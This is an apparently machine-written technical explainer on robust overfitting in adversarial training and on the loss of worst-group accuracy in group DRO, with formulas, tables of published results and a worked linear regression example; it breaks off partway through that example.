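# Robust overfitting in adversarial training and the collapse of worst-group accuracy in group-robust training

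## What do adversarial training and group-robust training try to achieve?

Adversarial training and group-robust training both train a classifier, usually a neural network, to do well in its worst case instead of on average. In adversarial training, the worst case is a small, deliberately chosen change to the input, such as a slight shift in an image's colors that makes the network mislabel it. In group-robust training, it is the group of examples on which the network does worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Adversarial training is used mainly to protect networks against attack, and group-robust training mainly to keep them from relying on misleading patterns in their training data. Both methods solve the same kind of mathematical problem and can lose much of their benefit late in training.

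### Ordinary training and interpolation

A classifier assigns a label to an input. A neural network classifier uses many adjustable parameters, or weights, written together as $\theta$. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network's output $f_\theta(x)$ for an input $x$ matches the correct label $y$. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. It is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

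Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the $n$ training examples. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM):

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The ultimate goal is good performance on new examples. The generalization gap is the difference between the loss on new examples and the loss on the training examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the classical theory of this gap using CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Classical theory guarantees a small gap only if the set of functions the learning method can choose from is limited. If the set contains, for every possible training sample, some function that fits it, then a good fit is no evidence of good performance on new data.

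Modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples. Such networks can interpolate, which means they fit the training data with zero error and a loss that approaches zero, and they can still generalize well. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10. It labeled 100% of the training images and 89% of the test images correctly. When they trained it without random cropping or a penalty on large weights, test accuracy fell only to about 86%. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones, the network again reached 100% on the training set, so it was flexible enough to memorize arbitrary labels. Its test accuracy was then 9.8%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes.

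Researchers only partly understand why interpolation is usually harmless for average accuracy. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data but make different predictions on new inputs, so generalization depends heavily on which setting the training procedure reaches. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small batch of examples at a time and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues showed that SGD ends at a perfect fit with small weights. A common hypothesis is that in deep networks SGD similarly tends to find functions that are in some sense simple or smooth, and that these generalize well. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalization. Whatever the training procedure, if noisy labels would make even the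 best possible classifier err on a share $q$ of new examples, an interpolating network errs on at least that share too.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes it as common practice to train for as long as possible, because in ordinary training the test loss tends to keep falling along with the training loss.

### Adversarial training

A network with high average accuracy can still be very fragile. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and it reached 99.2% test accuracy. Its accuracy dropped to 6.4% under a simple attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

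Adversarial training replaces each training input with the worst input in its neighborhood:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of the $i$-th input, and its size $\|\delta_i\|$ may be at most a fixed radius $\epsilon$. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single number in the image (the $\ell_\infty$ norm); another is the Euclidean length of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm). On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, which means that each of an image's 3,072 color values, which range from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. The label $y_i$ stays the same, on the assumption that such a small change does not alter what the picture shows.

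The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. No practical method solves the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random perturbation within the radius and repeats the following step:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}), y)\Big)$$

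The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows whether raising each color value would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any total change larger than the radius back to the radius. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8. Suppose a pixel's red value is 7 above its original level. If the gradient there is positive, the step takes the change to 9 and clipping brings it back to 8. If the gradient is negative, the change falls to 5. PGD does this to all 3,072 values at once, then computes a new gradient at the perturbed image because the direction that raises the loss may have changed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes only one step, of size $\epsilon$, from the original image.

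After the last PGD step, training takes a normal SGD step on the weights, using the perturbed images in place of the originals. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, implies that for sufficiently smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation is the right one for lowering the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial training loss still fell steadily. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. This is good evidence that PGD comes close to the worst that gradient-based attacks can do, though it cannot rule out an isolated, much worse perturbation.

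Robust accuracy, the share of examples that the network still classifies correctly under attack, therefore always refers to a specified attack. One CIFAR-10 network from the same work correctly classified 87.3% of test images without an attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The three accuracies under attack are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack could only lower them.

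### Group DRO and its datasets

Group-robust training addresses a different weakness. A network may learn a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most training examples but has nothing to do with the task. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Bird type and background together define four groups. *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples* (Chiu and Ma, 2022) lists their sizes as 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right. Sagawa and colleagues found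 that a network trained with ERM reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds, but 60.0% on its worst group.

They used two more datasets with the same structure. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" occur so often in the contradictory pairs that a network can predict contradiction from them.

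| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | 1,387 (blond men) | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | 1,521 (entailment with a negation word) | 0.7% |

Small groups also make accuracy measurements noisy. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, and Sagawa and colleagues report standard deviations of 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points for worst-group accuracy, so differences of a point or two mean little. They built the Waterbirds dataset themselves, so they were able to split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set.

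Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst-off group. If $\hat L_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss in group $g$, and there are $m$ groups, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \hat L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g \, \hat L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ are nonnegative and sum to one. The two forms are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight sits on the largest term. The second form leads to a practical algorithm, since it allows the weights to shift gradually. One round goes as follows:

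1. Draw a group at random, draw examples from it and compute their loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on $\theta$, scaled by the group's new weight.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, with a loss of 2.0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and the step size is 0.01, the value that Chiu and Ma use. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that one batch contains both groups. The first weight becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.02} = 0.5101$ and the second $0.5 \times e^{0.005} = 0.5025$. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.504 and 0.496, and the network takes a gradient step on 0.504 times the first loss plus 0.496 times the second. This tiny change compounds over rounds. If the losses stayed constant, the first group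 would hold 82% of the weight after 100 rounds and 99% after 300. In real training, extra weight on the first group tends to lower its loss, which slows the shift. Only the difference between the losses matters, because each round multiplies the ratio of the two weights by $\exp(\eta_q(\hat L_1 - \hat L_2))$.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, was unstable in some settings. Their gradual version adds less than 5% to the running time of SGD. For convex losses, it has a convergence guarantee for the average of the network's weights over all rounds. The method requires predefined groups and a group label for each training example, but the network does not receive these labels at test time.

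### One template, two sets of distributions

Both objectives are cases of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the worst expected loss over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$$

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The template gives ERM if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training data with equal weight on each example, and group DRO if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mixture of the groups.

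For adversarial training, the set is the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the training data in ∞-Wasserstein distance. A Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another, and the ∞-Wasserstein version counts only the longest move. The training data put probability $1/n$ on each of $n$ examples, so the ball contains every distribution that results from moving this probability, whole or in parts, by at most $\epsilon$. Probability that starts at an example can't reach a loss higher than the maximum within $\epsilon$ of that example, and it reaches that maximum if all of it moves to the worst point. The worst expected loss over the ball is therefore the average of the individual worst-case losses, which is the adversarial training objective up to the constant factor $1/n$. Kuhn and colleagues prove this for bounded, closed input sets and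 a broad class of losses.

The probability must not move to a different label. *Adversarial flows* (2024) prevents this with a distance that becomes infinite if any probability changes its label. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) developed a softer variant in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, which replaces the fixed limit with a penalty on distance.

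Group DRO and adversarial training share a template but build their sets of distributions differently. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between changing how likely the observed outcomes are and changing the outcomes themselves. Group DRO takes the first approach by reweighting existing examples, so every distribution in its set consists of the same training images in different proportions. Adversarial training takes the second, keeping each example's weight at $1/n$ but moving the example to a new point that was not in the training data.

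The two sets also differ greatly in how many values can vary. Waterbirds has four groups, but any three of the group weights determine the fourth, and finding the worst group only requires comparing four averages. A perturbation of a single CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, and finding the worst perturbation is itself a hard problem.

Nothing prevents a method from doing both. Chiu and Ma minimize the largest group loss after perturbing the inputs within each group:

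$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The same two ingredients now appear in the training of language models. *TPO* (2026), a method for training on human preferences, combines the exponential update of group weights with perturbations of the numerical vectors that represent the words of a prompt.

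### The worst-case generalization gap

Like ERM, both methods can only minimize a loss on the training data. Write $\hat R(\theta)$ for the worst-case training loss and $R(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss on new data, which a test set estimates. In adversarial training, $\hat R$ is the average loss over the perturbed training examples, and $R$ is the expected loss when new examples undergo the same kind of attack. In group DRO, $\hat R$ is the largest group loss in the training data, and $R$ is the largest expected loss among the groups. Adding and subtracting $\hat R$ gives

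$$R(\theta) \;=\; \hat R(\theta) \;+\; \big(R(\theta) - \hat R(\theta)\big)$$

Worst-case test loss equals worst-case training loss plus the worst-case generalization gap. This identity holds for any network at any point in training, and for error rates as well as losses. A network can do badly in the worst case because its worst-case training loss stayed high, or because a low worst-case training loss did not carry over to new data. The identity separates these two failures but does not by itself explain them.

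In group-robust training, the group with the worst training loss may not be the group with the worst test loss. Suppose one group has a training loss of 0.2 and a test loss of 0.3, and another has 0.1 and 0.9. The worst training loss is 0.2, from the first group, and the worst test loss is 0.9, from the second. The worst-case gap is 0.7, slightly less than the second group's own gap of 0.8. In general, the worst-case gap is never larger than the largest gap of any single group. The group with the worst test loss has a training loss of at most $\hat R$, the worst training loss, so its own gap is at least as large as the worst-case gap. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses this fact to bound the worst-case gap.

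Small groups tend to have the largest gaps. As a rough guide, Sagawa and colleagues assume that a group's gap shrinks with the square root of its size. The gap for the 56 waterbirds on land would then be about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In one of their Waterbirds networks, trained with group DRO and a strong penalty on large weights, training and test accuracy differed by 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest.

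Adversarial training can also have a large gap between training and population risk, even without small groups to cause it. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have concentrated on the inner maximization (the attack), while current methods for language models leave this gap unaddressed. When a network fits even the worst-case versions of its training examples, $\hat R$ is close to zero, so the gap accounts for nearly all of the worst-case test loss.

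## How does each kind of robustness fall during training?

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images usually peaks partway through a run and then falls. Rice and colleagues documented this pattern in 2020 and named it robust overfitting. Group DRO can lose its advantage over ERM on the worst group once the network fits its training data. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found this worst-group collapse on two of their three datasets.

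### Robust overfitting on four datasets

In their main experiment, Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large version of a common design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They used ten-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 as the attack in both training and testing. The learning rate, which sets how far SGD moves the weights at each step, started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150.

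Robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs. Robust training error kept falling as test error rose, so the gap between them must have grown by more than 8.2 points.

The same thing happened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes):

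| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise | Test error without attack, best → final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% → 50.5% |

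The "best" figures are slightly optimistic because they are the lowest errors on the test set itself. When Rice and colleagues instead used 1,000 held-out training images to choose a checkpoint of a smaller CIFAR-10 network, its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint.

The ImageNet figure is less certain than the other three. Rice and colleagues obtained it by continuing to train a network that another group had already trained. The network's robust error fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose to 85.5%. Over the last five epochs, the error had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, compared with about 0.4 on the smaller datasets.

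Robust overfitting occurs with several attacks and training methods. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, robust error rose by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on SVHN and 5.7 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it rose by 6.1 points when training used the one-step FGSM attack and by 5.6 points with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on the original images against stable predictions under attack. Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack abruptly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which this drop took 75 batches.

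On the three smaller datasets, error without an attack fell slightly while robust error rose, so a developer who tracked only ordinary test accuracy would see a network that was still improving. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images that a ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, classified correctly under attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last one. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of these images correctly. A high figure is expected, because images that once withstood an attack are probably easier than average. But it indicates that the network could still recognize the images, though a smaller perturbation was now enough to change its answer.

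### The role of the learning rate

The best CIFAR-10 checkpoint came so soon after the first cut in the learning rate that Rice and colleagues tested whether the sudden cut was to blame. Using a smaller residual network, they compared it with four smoother schedules:

- a reduction of 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs
- a constant rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, then a straight-line decline to 0.01 over the next 50
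- a gradual decline from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve
- a rise from 0 to 0.2 followed by a decline back to 0.

Smoother learning rate schedules made the error curve smoother, but robust overfitting still occurred, and none of them matched the best checkpoint from the sudden cut. With the schedule that rises and then falls, the best checkpoint came near the end of the run, so little of the fall in robustness was visible. Stretching that schedule to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse.

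Changing the size and timing of the sudden learning-rate cut did not prevent overfitting either. Cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, and cutting it only to 0.05 raised it to 49.3%, but robust error later rose in every case.

The SVHN results suggest that robust overfitting depends on a low learning rate rather than on the moment of the cut. The SVHN runs started at 0.01, a rate the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after epoch 100, and they overfit before any cut. With $\ell_2$ attacks, robust test error on SVHN was already rising after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues interpret this as evidence that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold. On CIFAR-10, the cut takes the rate below that threshold. The cut also sharply improves robust test error just before the error starts to rise, which is why the best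 checkpoint is so close to the start of overfitting.

Training can also end before robust accuracy starts to fall. The TRADES schedule cuts the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90 and stops at epoch 100. Under this schedule, Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall for a Wide ResNet but not for the smaller network.

### Replications and the size of the attack

More recent experiments reproduce the pattern. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD was tested against a stronger, twenty-step attack. Its robust test accuracy jumped after the learning rate cut at epoch 100 and then dropped. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a similar network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy peaked at 47.8% in epoch 108 and ended at 42.5%.

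How far robust accuracy falls depends on the attack radius. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports experiments on several datasets and networks with $\ell_\infty$ radii from 0 to 10/255, which showed no robust overfitting under weak attacks and a marked fall in robust accuracy under strong ones. Adversarial training with a radius of zero is ERM, because the images are unchanged, so robust overfitting appears as training moves away from ERM toward stronger attacks.

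Wei and colleagues found the same trend between 2/255 and 8/255, with only a mild fall at 2/255. Above 8/255, the fall became smaller again:

| Training radius | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final | Fall in points | Fall as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

This reversal is less clear in the last column, which gives the fall in relative terms. Networks trained at larger radii had lower robust accuracy before the fall, and all three lost about a tenth of it. The relative fall therefore levels off above 8/255 instead of clearly shrinking.

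The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates, also matters. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer that makes each update similarly strong in all directions of a weight matrix. They trained each network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Besides residual networks, they tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

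| Network | SGD, best → final robust accuracy | Muon, best → final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% → 41.7% | 43.9% → 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 44.1% → 37.2% | 46.7% → 43.8% |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | 41.1% → 39.2% | 46.6% → 46.8% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 31.0% → 26.2% | 30.4% → 19.9% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 34.3% → 25.6% | 31.8% → 23.0% |

With SGD, every network lost between 2 and 9 points of robust accuracy. Muon nearly eliminated the fall in two of the residual networks but doubled it in ViT-B. ViT-B's accuracy without an attack rose from 60.7% to 66.3% while its robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points. One final checkpoint in the table is slightly better than the "best" one, which can happen because Yan and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on a small validation set and then measured its accuracy on the full test set.

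Yan and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet against a mixture of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks ($\ell_1$ size is the sum of all the changes to the image). With SGD, its accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack fell from 22.2% to 8.4%. Because of the mixture of attacks, this result can't be compared directly with the ImageNet result of Rice and colleagues, but it confirms that accuracy under attack can fall severely on ImageNet.

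In a broader benchmark, *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluated 229 networks trained on seven datasets. Adversarial training produced larger generalization gaps than methods designed to keep predictions correct under random perturbations. This supports the finding of a large gap, but not the finding that robustness falls during training.

### Group DRO in networks that fit their training data

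Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO at the end of training, rather than tracking either method over time. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on other images, for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, they trained BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, for 20 epochs. They tuned the learning rate for ERM and used the same one for group DRO. The rate stayed constant for the image networks, so a cut in the learning rate can't explain the image results.

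They kept the usual settings for preventing overfitting, such as a weak penalty on large weights. These were too weak to stop the networks from fitting the training data almost perfectly:

| Dataset | Worst-group training accuracy, ERM / group DRO | Average test accuracy, ERM / group DRO | Worst-group test accuracy, ERM / group DRO | Advantage of group DRO on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
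| CelebA | 99.9% / 100.0% | 94.8% / 94.7% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 0.0 |
| MultiNLI | 99.9% / 99.0% | 82.5% / 82.0% | 65.7% / 66.4% | 0.7 |
| Waterbirds | 100.0% / 100.0% | 97.3% / 97.4% | 60.0% / 76.9% | 16.9 |

On CelebA, both methods fit the worst group's training examples almost perfectly, because a network that fits every example fits every group. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 100.0% in training and 41.1% on the test set, a gap of 58.9 points, compared with 5.3 points for average accuracy. Its low worst-group test accuracy was therefore due entirely to poor generalization. On MultiNLI, group DRO's advantage of 0.7 points is too small to matter, since worst-group accuracy there has standard deviations of about 1.5 points.

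Sagawa and colleagues write that they found no improvement in worst-group test accuracy, but their figures show an improvement of 16.9 points on Waterbirds. Chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain this. The standard deviations they report for Waterbirds imply about 640 test images in the worst group, which makes a 16.9-point difference more than six times its standard deviation. This calculation doesn't cover variation between training runs, which could be larger.

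Group DRO's advantage over ERM did shrink on Waterbirds, however. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods for worst-group accuracy on validation data, group DRO led by 27.7 points on Waterbirds, 41.1 on CelebA and 11.3 on MultiNLI. In the networks that fit their training data, it kept about 60% of that advantage on Waterbirds, none on CelebA and 6% on MultiNLI. If worst-group collapse means losing most or all of the advantage, it occurred on CelebA and MultiNLI but not on Waterbirds.

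Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, re-tested group DRO under harsher conditions, using small training sets with very strong spurious correlations. They applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the misleading pattern, so their experiment does not repeat the comparison of ERM and group DRO trained from the same starting point. Their validation data had the same imbalance as their training data and contained too few examples from the small groups to choose a model reliably. Sagawa and colleagues had avoided this problem on Waterbirds by balancing the validation set as well as the test set. With realistic data, a developer may not notice that worst-group accuracy has fallen.

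### Importance weights over hundreds of epochs

The results of Sagawa and colleagues do not settle how the effect of group weights changes during training. A slightly earlier study provides a detailed time course for importance weighting, a simpler method that multiplies the loss on each example by a fixed number, usually to make some kinds of examples count more.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, ranging from one that counted the loss on a dog image 256 times as much as the loss on a cat image to one that did the reverse. They tracked the share of test images that each network classified as dogs.

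Early in training, the weights had a strong effect on this share. Over 1,000 epochs the effect faded, and for most weightings the result became indistinguishable from training without weights. The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, while networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed 78% of the time. The comparison favors the first figure, because Byrd and Lipton first took a majority vote over nine random starts for each weighting. Even so, changing the weighting by a factor of thousands seems to have had little more effect than changing the random start.

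Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class to test whether the weights had no effect because cats and dogs are distinguishable, which would make a perfect classifier the same under any weighting. The network could still fit the training data, including the wrong labels, and the weights still had little effect.

Another of their experiments is closer to the goal of group-robust training. They gave one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a different weight from the other nine, both in training and when computing test accuracy, so training matched evaluation. The weighting helped at first, but the benefit wore off as training continued.

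The effect of the weights faded slowly, starting long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognize sentences with the same meaning, the networks with extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. BERT is usually trained for three or four epochs, so many practitioners would stop while the weights still had an effect.

A penalty on large network weights preserved part of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using the statistics of each batch. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class from the training set also had a lasting effect on predictions, and giving the remaining examples of that class more weight did not undo it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*,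 later explained mathematically why the effect fades.

These findings suggest two explanations for the Waterbirds exception, but neither is convincing. Training may have stopped before the effect of the group weights faded, since that effect can persist after training accuracy reaches 100%. The Waterbirds network took about 11,000 SGD steps, compared with about 64,000 for CelebA, but its learning rate was ten times higher, so it is unclear which network effectively trained for longer. Batch normalization could also have preserved some of the effect, but the CelebA network used it too, and group DRO had no advantage there.

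### When the falls begin and where they end

In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy falls during a single training run. Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group collapse by comparing two methods at the end of training, where they found no difference in worst-group accuracy. The comparison between the two failures therefore depends on how worst-group accuracy changed earlier in the group DRO runs.

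Sagawa and colleagues also ran the CelebA experiment for a single epoch with the same settings. Worst-group test accuracy was then 88.3% for group DRO and 25.0% for ERM, and by epoch 50 both were at 41.1%. Group DRO's accuracy also fell over time, by 47.2 points, but about a quarter of its lost advantage came from ERM's 16.1-point rise. Robust overfitting is measured only against adversarial training's own earlier performance, so a baseline's improvement doesn't contribute to it.

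The two failures also seem to begin at different stages. Robust training error must still have been above zero when robust overfitting began, because it kept falling afterward. Rice and colleagues found that, for every network width they tried, robust training error was higher at the best checkpoint than at the end of training. Robust overfitting can therefore start before the network interpolates the attacked training images.

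In contrast, the effect of importance weights faded only after Byrd and Lipton's networks had fit their training data perfectly. It is less clear whether group DRO follows the same pattern. On CelebA, its worst-group training accuracy was 85.1% after one epoch and 100.0% after 50. Test accuracy fell at some point between these two measurements, which do not show whether the fall started before or after the network reached a perfect fit. The nearest available evidence comes from training with fixed class weights, but group DRO's weights keep changing in response to the losses.

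Both failures leave ordinary accuracy largely intact, but they usually differ greatly in how much robustness remains. On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO ended with worst-group accuracy at or near that of ERM, losing almost all of its benefit. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 ended with a robust accuracy of 48.6%, down from 56.8%. Wei and colleagues describe the robustness of ordinarily trained networks on that dataset as negligible, so an overfit adversarially trained network keeps most of the protection that adversarial training gave it.

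There are exceptions on both sides. In the ImageNet experiment of Rice and colleagues with $\ell_2$ attacks, robust accuracy fell from 37.0% to 5.2%. Group DRO on Waterbirds behaved much like adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its worst-group accuracy fell 9.1 points, from 86.0% after one epoch to 76.9% after 300, and remained far above that of ERM.

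## Why do group weights stop mattering once the network fits its data?

On CelebA, group DRO ended no better than ERM on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues note that a network that fits every training example is optimal for both methods. Many networks do so, however, and group DRO could in principle have found one that works better for small groups. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that in certain simplified models, the weights change the path of training, but training still ends at the solution that ERM reaches.

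### Linear regression

The result covers generalized reweighting, which is Zhai and colleagues' term for any method that gives training example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The weights sum to one and may change over time. ERM gives every example a weight of $1/n$, importance weighting uses other fixed values, and group DRO splits each group's current weight equally among its examples.

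The simplest case is a linear model, $f_\theta(x) = \langle\theta, x\rangle$, with more parameters than training examples and the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(f_\theta(x) - y)^2$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \big(\langle\theta^{(t)}, x_i\rangle - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

Each term in the sum is a number times a training input. The weights affect only these numbers, so every change in $\theta$ lies in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all their linear combinations. If the inputs are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), exactly one point that $\theta$ can reach fits all $n$ labels. If the training loss approaches zero, $\theta$ must approach that point, whatever the weights were during training.

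Consider two training examples, $x_1 = (1,1,0)$ with label $y_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = (1,0,1)$ with label $y_2 = -1$. Starting from $\theta = 0$, the model predicts 0 for both, so the first step takes $\theta$ to $\eta\,(q_1 - q_2,\; q_1,\; -q_2)$, which depends on the weights $q_1$ and $q_2$. With a learning rate of 0.5, equal weights give $(0, 0.25, -0.25)$, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give $(0.40, 0.45, -0.05)$.

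After any number of steps, $\theta$ has the form $a x_1 + b x_2 = (a+b,\, a,\, b)$. To fit both labels, it must satisfy $2a + b = 1$ and $a + 2b = -1$. The only solution is $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, which gives $\theta = (0, 1, -1)$. The weights do not appear in these equations, so the limit is the same for any positive weights. The setting $(c,\, 1-c,\, -1-c)$ fits the data for every number $c$, but gradient descent from zero can only reach the one with $c = 0$.

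The model's prediction for a new input, $(1,0,0)$, shows how the effect of the weights fades:

| Weights $q_1$, $q_2$ | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | −0.40 | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0 |

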